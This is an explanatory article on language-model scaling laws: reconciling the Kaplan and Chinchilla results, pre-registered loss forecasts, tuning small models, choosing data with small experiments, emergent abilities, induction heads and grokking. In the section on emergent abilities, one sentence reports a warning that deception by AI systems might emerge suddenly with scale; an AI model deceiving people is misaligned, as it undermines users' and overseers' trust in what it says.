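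The last layer matters because it accounts for a large part of a tiny model's compute but only a small part of a big model's. Warmup is the start of training, when researchers gradually raise the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, and for the smallest ones it lasted longer than the ideal training run. These models therefore seemed to need more text than they did, so the amount of text needed seemed to grow more slowly with model size than it does.

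Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the disagreement came instead from how the learning rate falls during training, but correcting this changed little. Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) independently traced part of the disagreement to the last layer, using models of up to 5 million parameters.

The corrected experiments took 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for one set of runs and 2.0 × 10²⁰ for tuning, together about 1/1,600 of Chinchilla's compute. Extrapolating from them gave a best model size for Chinchilla's budget that was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. So researchers could have found the right split between model size and training data in 2020 without more compute, if they had run their small experiments differently. Porian and colleagues did, however, have the advantage of knowing which answer they were trying to reproduce.

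The 2022 study had an error of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of its data points from the colours in a published graph and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early, as Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published version worse. The stated uncertainty was a warning sign, because justifying such a small value would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The original constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 used for Chinchilla. With the new constants, Chinchilla's split of compute between parameters and tokens was close to ideal, since the two sides of the condition for the best split are almost equal (0.028 and 0.027).

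Both versions of the formula give an estimate of how much compute the mistake of 2020 wasted. A run at 20 tokens per parameter would have matched Gopher's predicted loss with less than a third of Gopher's compute under the original constants, or about half under the new ones. Gopher is also four times as large as Chinchilla, so it takes about four times as much compute to run.

Twenty tokens per parameter is best only if we ignore the compute needed to run the model after training. A company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained on more tokens. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training on 234 tokens per parameter reaches the same loss as training on 20, with 62% fewer parameters but 67% more training compute.

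### Forecasts made before the result was known

Most scaling laws describe runs that have already finished. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an example of a real forecast. OpenAI wanted to predict GPT-4's loss on its own internal code, which was not part of the training data. It trained smaller models with the same method, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a formula that depends only on compute:

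L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run had started, without using any of its results, and GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the curve. (It also forecast a coding score, which is a harder problem.)

For the hypothetical run of 10²⁷ FLOP and $0.8 billion in the previous section, a test with 1/10,000 of the compute would cost about $80,000 at the same price per operation. Even dozens of such tests would be a tiny part of its budget.

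Outsiders can't check much of OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The GPT-4 Technical Report shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's and doesn't give the fitted constants. OpenAI also didn't publish the forecast before the run ended, so readers have to trust that it would have reported a failed forecast.

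A forecast from 2026 is easier to check because Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, announced it in advance. Marin predicted that a run of 10²³ FLOP would reach a loss of 2.252. The model was a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the final loss was lower than the forecast.

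Forecasts can go wrong over much smaller increases in compute than OpenAI's. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the 2022 formula to the smaller runs from the original study and used it to predict the loss of larger ones, with up to 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The predictions were clearly worse than when the fit included the large runs, and they deteriorated as the gap in compute widened. OpenAI may have done better over a 10,000-fold gap because its task was easier. It had to predict the loss for only one planned way of scaling up, while Li and Maddison tested many ways of splitting the same compute.

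Their own model also accounts for batch size, the amount of text processed per training step. Small batches give a noisier estimate of how each parameter should change, and this noise adds to the loss. The model predicted losses well at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used to fit it. But the largest run it was tested on used only 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/50,000 of the compute used to pretrain Kimi K2.

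### Forecasting the whole training curve

Laboratories also want to know what loss to expect halfway through a run, so that they can notice problems or stop a poor run early. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that they could roughly predict later losses from the early part of a curve. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reported a more precise regularity, which the researchers call collapse. The curves of small and large models lie almost on top of one another when each model's progress is plotted as a fraction of its run and its loss as a multiple of its final loss, with the irreducible part subtracted from both losses.

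Suppose a small model's loss after 30% of training is 1.1 times its final loss. If a large model trained in the same way has a loss of 2.2 at that point, it should finish at about 2.0.

The first study used small models and a simplified training method. Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, found that collapse also occurs under more practical conditions if every model size has the same number of tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule, and the same share of the run over which AdamW in effect averages its updates. They didn't need the irreducible loss and could divide by the final loss alone. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models don't collapse because these settings varied between sizes.

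The team then trained a family of models called Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. In the original run of the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the training loss rose visibly only after 90% of training. The team compared its loss curve with the 500-million-parameter model's and found that the problem had begun at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of chips. The cause was a numerical fault in the code that computes the loss. After fixing it, the team restarted from an earlier point, and the run followed the expected curve.

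Collapse can also reduce the compute needed for tuning. Bergsma and colleagues compared several weight decay settings in models of 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters. By predicting final losses from the partial curves, they could pick a nearly optimal setting after 30% of training for the smaller model and 10% for the larger. Choosing whichever run had the lowest loss at that point failed for the smaller model.

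The shape of the loss curve depends heavily on the learning rate, because loss drops faster when the learning rate falls near the end of training. The Multi-Power Law accounts for this by combining a power law for overall progress with terms for each reduction in the learning rate. *Puro-2B* (2026) adapts this law to its own training runs. *Universal scaling law* (2026) gives a formula for the shared curve, which earlier work had only measured, and a rule for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay to the length of the run.

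These methods work best on carefully planned families of models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested forecasts on 682 real training runs from many sources. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and had to predict eight later points. The score is 0 for a forecast that simply repeats the last value and 1 for a perfect one:

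| Type of run | Best language model | Curve-fitting program LC-PFN |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning, loss | 0.66 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly reward | 0.43 (Claude Opus 5) | at most 0.13 |
| Runs shared by individual users | 0.31 (Claude Opus 5) | 0.07 |

A language model that could read the code forecast smooth loss curves hardly better than a program given only the numbers. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol three related runs helped much more, cutting its error by 39%. Reinforcement learning was harder to forecast because rewards are noisy, which matters now that post-training is a larger part of model development.

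Knowledge of training methods helped when the early loss curve contained no clue about the outcome. Zhao and colleagues trained small models in which a change to the code took effect only after the first 20% of training, the part shown to the forecasting models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs of runs.

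Zhao and colleagues also replayed ten groups of pretraining runs to see how much compute forecasts could save. In each group, they continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would have the lowest final loss. This achieved almost as low a loss as training every run, with about a third of the compute. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, choosing runs by forecast worked no better than continuing the ones already ahead.

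### What makes a forecast fail

The constants of a scaling law depend on the kind of text and how it is divided into tokens. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predict how fast loss falls as training data increases, using two properties of the text: how quickly the relation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to guess with more context. The predictions matched experiments on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

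A laboratory that changes its data mix after the small runs needs a new fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a public set of results on a later stage of training, has a separate curve for each combination of data mix and learning rate. The best split of compute between model size and amount of training data seems less sensitive to the data mix. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew as compute raised to the power of 0.50 when they repeated their experiments on general web text, and 0.53 on computer code.

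Repeated text causes a different problem, because the formula counts every token as new. Hoffmann and colleagues expected their results to hold only for models trained on their data no more than once. DeepSeek later found an exponent of 0.578 on the OpenWebText2 dataset and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek repeated text during training, because the dataset has only about 30 billion tokens.

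Poorly tuned or unstable runs can distort the fitted loss curve. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) extrapolates the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model from 120 billion training tokens to about 200 billion. The forecasts were accurate for three learning rates but poor for the lowest. At that rate, the model learned so slowly that its loss curve had not begun to flatten, so the fitted curve kept falling too steeply.

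A good fit doesn't help if the large run becomes unstable, as Kimi K2's rehearsal model did when its attention scores grew out of control. Zhao and colleagues found no reliable way to detect such failures early. When a failure was 2% of the planned training away, the best language models could tell a failing run from a healthy one about three times in four. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, all methods but one missed more than half of the failures. The remaining method checked the same measurement that the researchers had used to define many of the failures.

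The irreducible loss is hard to estimate because small models are far above it. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their formulas, although they noted that the curve must flatten eventually. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that leave it out find that loss falls roughly as C^−0.05, where C is training compute. When the fit includes an irreducible term, the loss above that term falls roughly as C^−0.15.

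Formulas with and without an irreducible term can give similar predictions over the range of the small runs but diverge beyond it. Without the term, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the predicted loss by 11%, so a hundredfold increase would lower it from 1.94 to 1.54, which is below both estimates of the irreducible loss. This comparison is only illustrative because the studies used different text.

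Two formulas with the same shape can predict different gains from more compute. For Chinchilla, the original constants give a loss of 1.94 and the corrected ones give 1.97. At a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, they give 1.78 and 1.86. The correction therefore reduces the predicted gain from that extra compute by about 30%, from 0.16 to 0.11.

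## Testing a new method on small models

Laboratories use most small experiments to choose between methods, not to forecast a loss. Researchers may want to know which of two optimizers, network designs or text collections to use in the large run. They only need to rank the two correctly. If the losses predicted from small runs are 0.05 too low for both methods, the ranking is still correct.

The danger is that the ranking changes with scale. Suppose the losses of two imaginary methods follow these formulas, where x is training compute in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP:

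Method A: 1.80 + 1.40/x^0.15

Method B: 1.80 + 1.50/x^0.17

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with A | Loss with B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.200 | 3.300 | A |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.791 | 2.814 | A |
| 10²⁰ | 2.502 | 2.486 | B |
| 10²² | 2.152 | 2.113 | B |
| 10²⁴ | 1.976 | 1.943 | B |

The two curves cross at about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A laboratory that tested both methods only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would choose A, but B is better for any large run. At 10²⁴ FLOP, B's loss is only 0.033 lower, but A would need about four times as much compute to match it.

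A second test at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have given a warning by showing A's lead shrink from 0.100 to 0.023. Moonshot's researchers similarly saw Muon's advantage over AdamW shrink in larger models, and they found a fix before the large run. By contrast, the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with compute, so very small tests would have undervalued it.

### Why small models are hard to tune

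Some apparent reversals occur because researchers found good hyperparameters for one method and poor ones for the other, so the result mostly reflects the tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poor tuning is the main reason small experiments have a reputation for being unreliable. An earlier survey had concluded that scaling laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer can't be trusted.

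The team, from Meta and New York University, trained models of seven sizes on educational web pages. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to guide their decisions, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. For each run, they drew random values from wide ranges for seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and warmup length. They did more than 800 runs at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest.

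The researchers then fitted the scaling law using different numbers of these runs:

| Combinations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Still too noisy for a reliable fit |
| 64 | A clear law, but poor forecasts for larger models |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Other refinements mattered less, because a rough law was visible without them. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and amount of data halved the squared error for the largest model, and lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut it by 98%.

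Lourie and colleagues found that how they counted parameters made little difference, while Porian and colleagues found that the last layer distorted the scaling law of 2020. These findings seem to conflict, but Porian and colleagues studied how the best model size grows with compute, whereas Lourie and colleagues forecast the loss of models only eight times as large as those in the fit.

Small models are harder to tune because fewer combinations of hyperparameters work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. (Bits per character is a version of the loss that doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens.) Four random tries have a 28% chance of including a good combination at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. The smaller model needs about 16 tries to reach the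 same chance.

Part of the explanation may be that hyperparameters mainly affect the reducible part of the loss, which shrinks as models grow. If poor hyperparameters raise this part by 20%, they add 0.20 to the loss when the reducible part is 1.0, but only 0.04 when it is 0.2. Lourie and colleagues built several formulas on this idea. All of them described the losses better than a formula that ignored hyperparameters, but none did so precisely.

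The number of settings that matter also falls. Near the best combination, the loss is shaped like a bowl that is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. The effective number of hyperparameters, γ, is the number of steep directions. If M is the number of random tries, the expected gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss shrinks roughly as

gap ∝ M^(−2/γ)

Halving the gap to a model's best loss takes 1.4 times as many runs when γ, the effective number of hyperparameters, is 1, twice as many when γ is 2, and 2.8 times as many when γ is 3. In one example, Lourie and colleagues calculate that a model with one effective hyperparameter needs 14 runs to get as close to its best loss as a model with two does in 100. A model with three would need 858. This assumes the models have the same range of losses and repeated runs give identical results. In the experiments, the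 effective number of hyperparameters fell to one as models grew.

A method that is hard to tune will look worse in a small experiment than in a large one, unless researchers tune it much more thoroughly than they usually do.

### A test case: where to put the normalisation layers

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on where to place a transformer's normalisation layers, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. These layers rescale the numbers passing through a network to keep them in a manageable range. The original 2017 transformer applied them after adding each block's output to its input (post-norm). A 2018 paper moved them in front of each block (pre-norm), which made training more stable. A 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most cases but post-norm for translation with plenty of data. Pre-norm became the accepted answer only in 2020, after a theoretical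 analysis of the start of training.

The team trained both designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, fitted scaling laws to the results from the two smaller sizes and checked them against the largest. The team made many more attempts with post-norm at the smaller sizes because it was harder to tune.

These experiments were cheap because compute grows with the square of model size when the amount of text grows in proportion to the parameters. A model of 1 billion parameters is about 256 times as large as one of 4 million, so training it once costs as much as training the smaller one 256² = 65,536 times. The same calculation gives the cost of the whole case study:

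| Parameters | Runs for the price of one at 1 billion | Runs in the case study | Cost in 1-billion-parameter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 65,536 | 639 | 0.01 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 640 | 0.6 |
| 134 million | 64 | 256 | 4.0 |

The total is less than five runs at 1 billion parameters would require. Nearly all of it went to the largest models, even though they had the fewest runs.

Before comparing the designs, the team confirmed that the search had come close to the best settings for both, though good settings were rarer for post-norm. As models grew, pre-norm clearly became easier to tune, but many post-norm runs still ended at the same poor loss. On benchmarks easy enough for such small models, the two designs had about the same accuracy at the same loss, so the team could compare them by loss alone.

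Pre-norm had the lower loss across the sizes tested, but which design was predicted to do better at much larger sizes depended on how the curves were fitted. Post-norm eventually had the lower predicted loss when each design was fitted with its own irreducible loss, but pre-norm stayed lower when both shared one.

Small runs can't show which assumption is right. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the scaling law several times, each time with an independent set of runs, the curves matched near the data, but the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely.

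The team chose pre-norm because it did better where they had data and was easier to tune at every size. The choice was sensible, but they already knew that pre-norm was the accepted answer. Without that knowledge, researchers in 2018 might have taken the crossing curves as a reason to keep post-norm.

Lourie and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between model sizes. Suppose a laboratory trains models at four evenly spaced sizes and wants to forecast the loss one step beyond the largest. An error in the largest model's loss shifts the forecast by the same amount, an error in the smallest has half that effect, and an error in the second-smallest has none. If each step up in size requires four times as much compute per run, the largest size should get about 20% fewer runs than the next one down, but 3.2 times as much compute in total. The team has not yet tried this method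 in practice.

The approach has only been tested far below the frontier. The largest model tested took less than 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, under 1/150,000 of the compute used to pretrain Kimi K2. Problems like the runaway attention scores that Moonshot met at 53 billion parameters may never show up in models this small. The approach also applies only to changes in the model or its training, not to changes in the data. Models with equal losses tend to have similar abilities if they were trained on the same text, but may not if they were trained on different text.

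### Carrying hyperparameters over to a larger model

No laboratory can afford to try 256 combinations of settings on a frontier model, so researchers have to find good settings on smaller models and transfer them. Copying the settings unchanged can fail because the best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, that is, as each layer passes more values to the next.

Maximal update parametrisation, which Yang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts the network and its learning rates so that the best settings stay roughly the same at every width. The main rule follows from a short argument:

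1. In a layer of width n, each output is a sum of n terms, and each term is an input multiplied by a parameter.
2. Optimizers such as AdamW change every parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large or small the gradient is.
3. These changes are coordinated, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. The output changes by roughly n times the learning rate.
4. To keep this change the same in a wider network, researchers have to lower the learning rate in proportion to the width:

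learning rate of large model = learning rate of small model × (small width / large width)

For example, if a learning rate of 0.004 works best at a width of 256, a network 32 times as wide, with a width of 8,192, should use 0.000125. Without the correction, each step would change the layer's outputs about 32 times too much.

This rule applies to the layers inside the network. The table that turns tokens into numbers keeps its learning rate, because each token selects one row and no sum grows with width. The parameters' random starting values need a different correction. Random terms partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of n, and the starting values shrink by the same factor. The final layer's starting values are even smaller.

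The basic rule covers only width, so later researchers have worked on rules for depth, batch size and the length of training. Other teams find the best learning rate at several small sizes and fit a formula to the results, much like a scaling law for loss. According to Lourie and colleagues, many of these methods work reasonably well, probably because large models are less sensitive to their settings, so a small error in the transferred learning rate does little damage.

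### How OpenAI tested ideas for GPT-4.5

Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pretraining for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (early 2025), discussed the preparations for the model with two colleagues in a recorded conversation. According to a column about the conversation by the company Timewell, improvements in small experiments often disappear or reverse at large scale. OpenAI therefore started with GPT-4's design, which it knew to be stable, and added new elements one at a time to see whether each still helped as the runs grew.

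These tests included large runs. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes one of the speakers as saying "we had a number of very large de-risking runs". Work had begun about a year before the training run, but some results still surprised the team. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automated summary, lists how differently the various parts of the project scaled as one of the team's more surprising findings.

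The accounts are useful evidence that a leading laboratory found small tests insufficient, but they leave out which ideas failed, the sizes at which they failed, and how thoroughly OpenAI had tuned the small models. Some of the failures may have been tuning problems like those Lourie and colleagues describe.

The choice of test data can also make a method look better than it is. One speaker warned that if the test text is too similar to the training text, a change that helps a model memorise will seem to make it smarter. OpenAI's best test set was still its own internal code, which it had also used to forecast GPT-4's loss.

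According to the speaker in Lockwood's notes, OpenAI's research was mostly limited by compute up to GPT-4, but some of it became "much more data bound" with GPT-4.5. As good data becomes scarcer, a laboratory depends more on small experiments to choose the right data.

### Choosing training data

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often experiments on small models correctly show which of two datasets is better. The team prepared 25 collections of text that differed in source and in how strictly they were filtered. On each collection, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and repeated each size with three random seeds. This produced 1,050 models and took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips, which explains why few teams run such tests.

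For each of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 collections, the researchers checked whether the collection that produced the better small model also produced the better model at 1 billion parameters, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Models of 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better collection about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and used roughly 2% of the compute.

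An accuracy of 80% means about 60 wrong choices out of 300. Many of these probably involved datasets of similar quality, where the wrong choice makes little difference. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between repeated runs on the same data could reach 2 percentage points, so it is uncertain which dataset in a close pair is better.

A scaling law fitted to several sizes should in principle do better than a ranking at one size, because it can predict that two curves will cross. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting such laws, and none gave better decisions than the simple ranking for the same compute. The ranking's high accuracy suggests that few of the curves crossed between the small sizes and 1 billion parameters. The measured curves did cross often, but the researchers could not easily tell real crossings from noise, and extrapolating a curve makes the noise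 worse.

How well small models predicted the target runs depended heavily on the benchmark. Results on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, were predictable with about 1/100,000 of the target runs' compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than chance until the test models were as large as the target.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) explains much of this difference by the ratio of a benchmark's signal to its noise. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score varies over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average. A benchmark can mislead because all models score about the same or because each model's score jumps around. The ratio predicted how often small models gave the right ranking, with a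 correlation of 0.79, while neither signal nor noise did so alone.

The team also tested a different way of scoring answers. The usual score counts only right and wrong answers. If one model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in 10 and another gives it 1 in 1,000, both may get the question wrong and score zero. Bits per byte captures the difference by measuring how much probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. It improved the ranking of datasets on 90% of the benchmarks:

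| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Correct rankings, usual score | Correct rankings, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
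| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |

The ratios come from models with 1 billion parameters, and the rankings compare models of 150 million parameters with models of 1 billion.

The gains in mathematics are less useful than they look, because Heineman and colleagues measured both the small and the large models in bits per byte. Magnusson and colleagues used small models' probabilities to predict which large model would give more correct answers, which is harder. Their predictions were right about 80% of the time for programming but hardly more often than chance for mathematics. Small models can therefore show which data makes a correct mathematical solution more probable, but that may not be the data that helps a larger model solve more problems.

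Other improvements need almost no extra training. Heineman and colleagues averaged each model's scores over its last few checkpoints, which raised the share of correct rankings on a 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. They also found that using only 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects improved decisions by 2.6 percentage points over the full set. Faulty questions may be part of the reason. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, half were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios.

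### Why reasoning training shows little on a very small model

Better scoring can't make every small experiment informative. Reinforcement learning for reasoning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If all its attempts at a problem fail and get the same grade, training has no better attempt to reinforce.

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the model solves the problem at least once in 96% of cases, and training can reinforce the successful attempts. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, all 64 attempts fail more than 99% of the time. A laboratory that compared two forms of reasoning training on a model with this lower success rate would see both score close to zero, even if one worked far better on a large model.

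On GSM8K and Minerva MATH, models of 150 million parameters ranked training datasets no better than chance with the usual scoring. Before larger models showed the value of reasoning training, testing it on a model this weak would probably have made it look useless for mathematics.

Researchers can test a new method on easier tasks. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used game puzzles, which small models can solve often enough to learn from. But a laboratory would still need a larger model to find out whether the method also works for mathematics or programming.

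This also affects how to read Barnett's estimate that half of 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2 used. A method can be testable at that scale and still show no benefit there, in which case researchers may well abandon it.

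## Why an ability can seem to appear suddenly

Experiments on small models can miss an ability, just as they can miss the value of a training method. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger models have.

One of their examples was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³ FLOP. Scores then rose steeply. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) gives figures for three-digit addition alone. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

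Another example was MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exam questions. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP scored no better than guessing (25%), while models trained with 3–5 × 10²³ FLOP scored much higher.

These results alarmed forecasters because anyone who had tested only the smaller models would have predicted that larger ones would fail too. This had already happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that its network design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test without the changes they had suggested, after being trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Wei and colleagues warned that harmful behaviour, such as deception, might emerge in the same way.

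However, the compute at which an ability appears varies between models. A version of Moonlight, which Moonshot trained as a trial for a larger model, scored 60% on MMLU after about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. With close to that much compute, the models of 2022 still scored around chance. Gopher used about 30 times as much compute to reach the same score as Moonlight. Some of the difference may be because Moonlight's training text resembled exam questions more closely.

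### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

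accuracy on whole answers = p¹⁰

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Accuracy on whole answers | Expected correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 | 21 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 120 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 percentage points to the score on whole answers, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 25 points.

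A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 200 questions, the weakest model in the table has an 82% chance of scoring zero. Researchers would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors within an answer are not independent, but their experiments on GPT-3 models fitted the formula fairly well. They tested four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy on whole answers jumped between sizes, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly as the models got larger. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

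The team couldn't run many of the other models, so it turned to published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities on an existing hand-labelled list. This is weak evidence on its own, because widely used rules would account for more of the cases anyway. The team also ran a more direct test, using tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump under multiple-choice scoring. The jumps disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

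Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to compress images and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" seemed to appear suddenly.

### Jumps that remain with smoother scoring

Users often need the whole answer to be correct. A program with one wrong token may not run. Raising accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.90 more than triples the number of correct ten-token answers, so a gradual improvement in accuracy can produce a real jump in usefulness. Counting wrong tokens can also be a poor measure of arithmetic, since a wrong first digit counts the same as a wrong last digit. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under one measure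 and grows steadily under another.

Errors compounding over many tokens can't explain the jump on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared scores on such tests with training loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 benchmarks.

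Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and English and Chinese versions of the school mathematics test GSM8K), models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Scores then climbed gradually rather than jumping, but a forecaster with data from only one side of that threshold would still mispredict scores on the other side.

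Du and colleagues then checked whether smoother scoring removed the threshold on the two exam benchmarks. The probability that models gave the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but this didn't mean the models knew more. On a question with four options, a model that confidently picks one at random averages 1.5. It could halve that score just by becoming less confident, because giving each option a probability of 25% scores 0.75. Before the threshold, no model scored below 0.75.

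This weakens the evidence from LaMDA, because some of its smooth improvement could have come from lower confidence. It doesn't affect the arithmetic results, which rely on a different measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Sudden changes during training

Some abilities appear abruptly while a single model is training. The best-known example in language models is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied at Anthropic. An attention head is a part of a transformer that decides which earlier tokens to draw information from. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text, using two heads in different layers:

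1. One head copies information about the previous token into each position. If the text contains "Professor Lindqvist", the position of "Lindqvist" now carries the information that "Professor" came before it.
2. When "Professor" occurs again, the induction head looks for an earlier position that carries this information. It finds "Lindqvist" and makes that name more probable as the next token.

The second head can't do this without the first, which helps explain why the ability doesn't grow steadily from the start.

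Olsson and colleagues tracked how well 34 transformers used earlier text over the course of training by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared during a short period early in training, at the same time as the induction heads. The change produced a visible bump in the training loss.

When the team altered the network design to change when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability. For large models, the evidence that induction heads cause most of the improvement is only correlational.

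In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues extended this work to other simple skills, such as completing a pattern or identifying the right person in a sentence. They used Pythia, a family of public models with copies saved throughout training. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved copies, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring rule did not create the jump.

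The team then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and inserted them into the model from just before it. With these patterns, the earlier model showed most of the ability. It therefore already had most of what it needed, apart from the right attention patterns.

### Delayed generalisation, or "grokking"

A network can also appear to learn nothing useful for a long time and then suddenly succeed. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock. They used half of all possible problems for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy on the training problems was almost perfect after fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the test problems hardly changed for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect.

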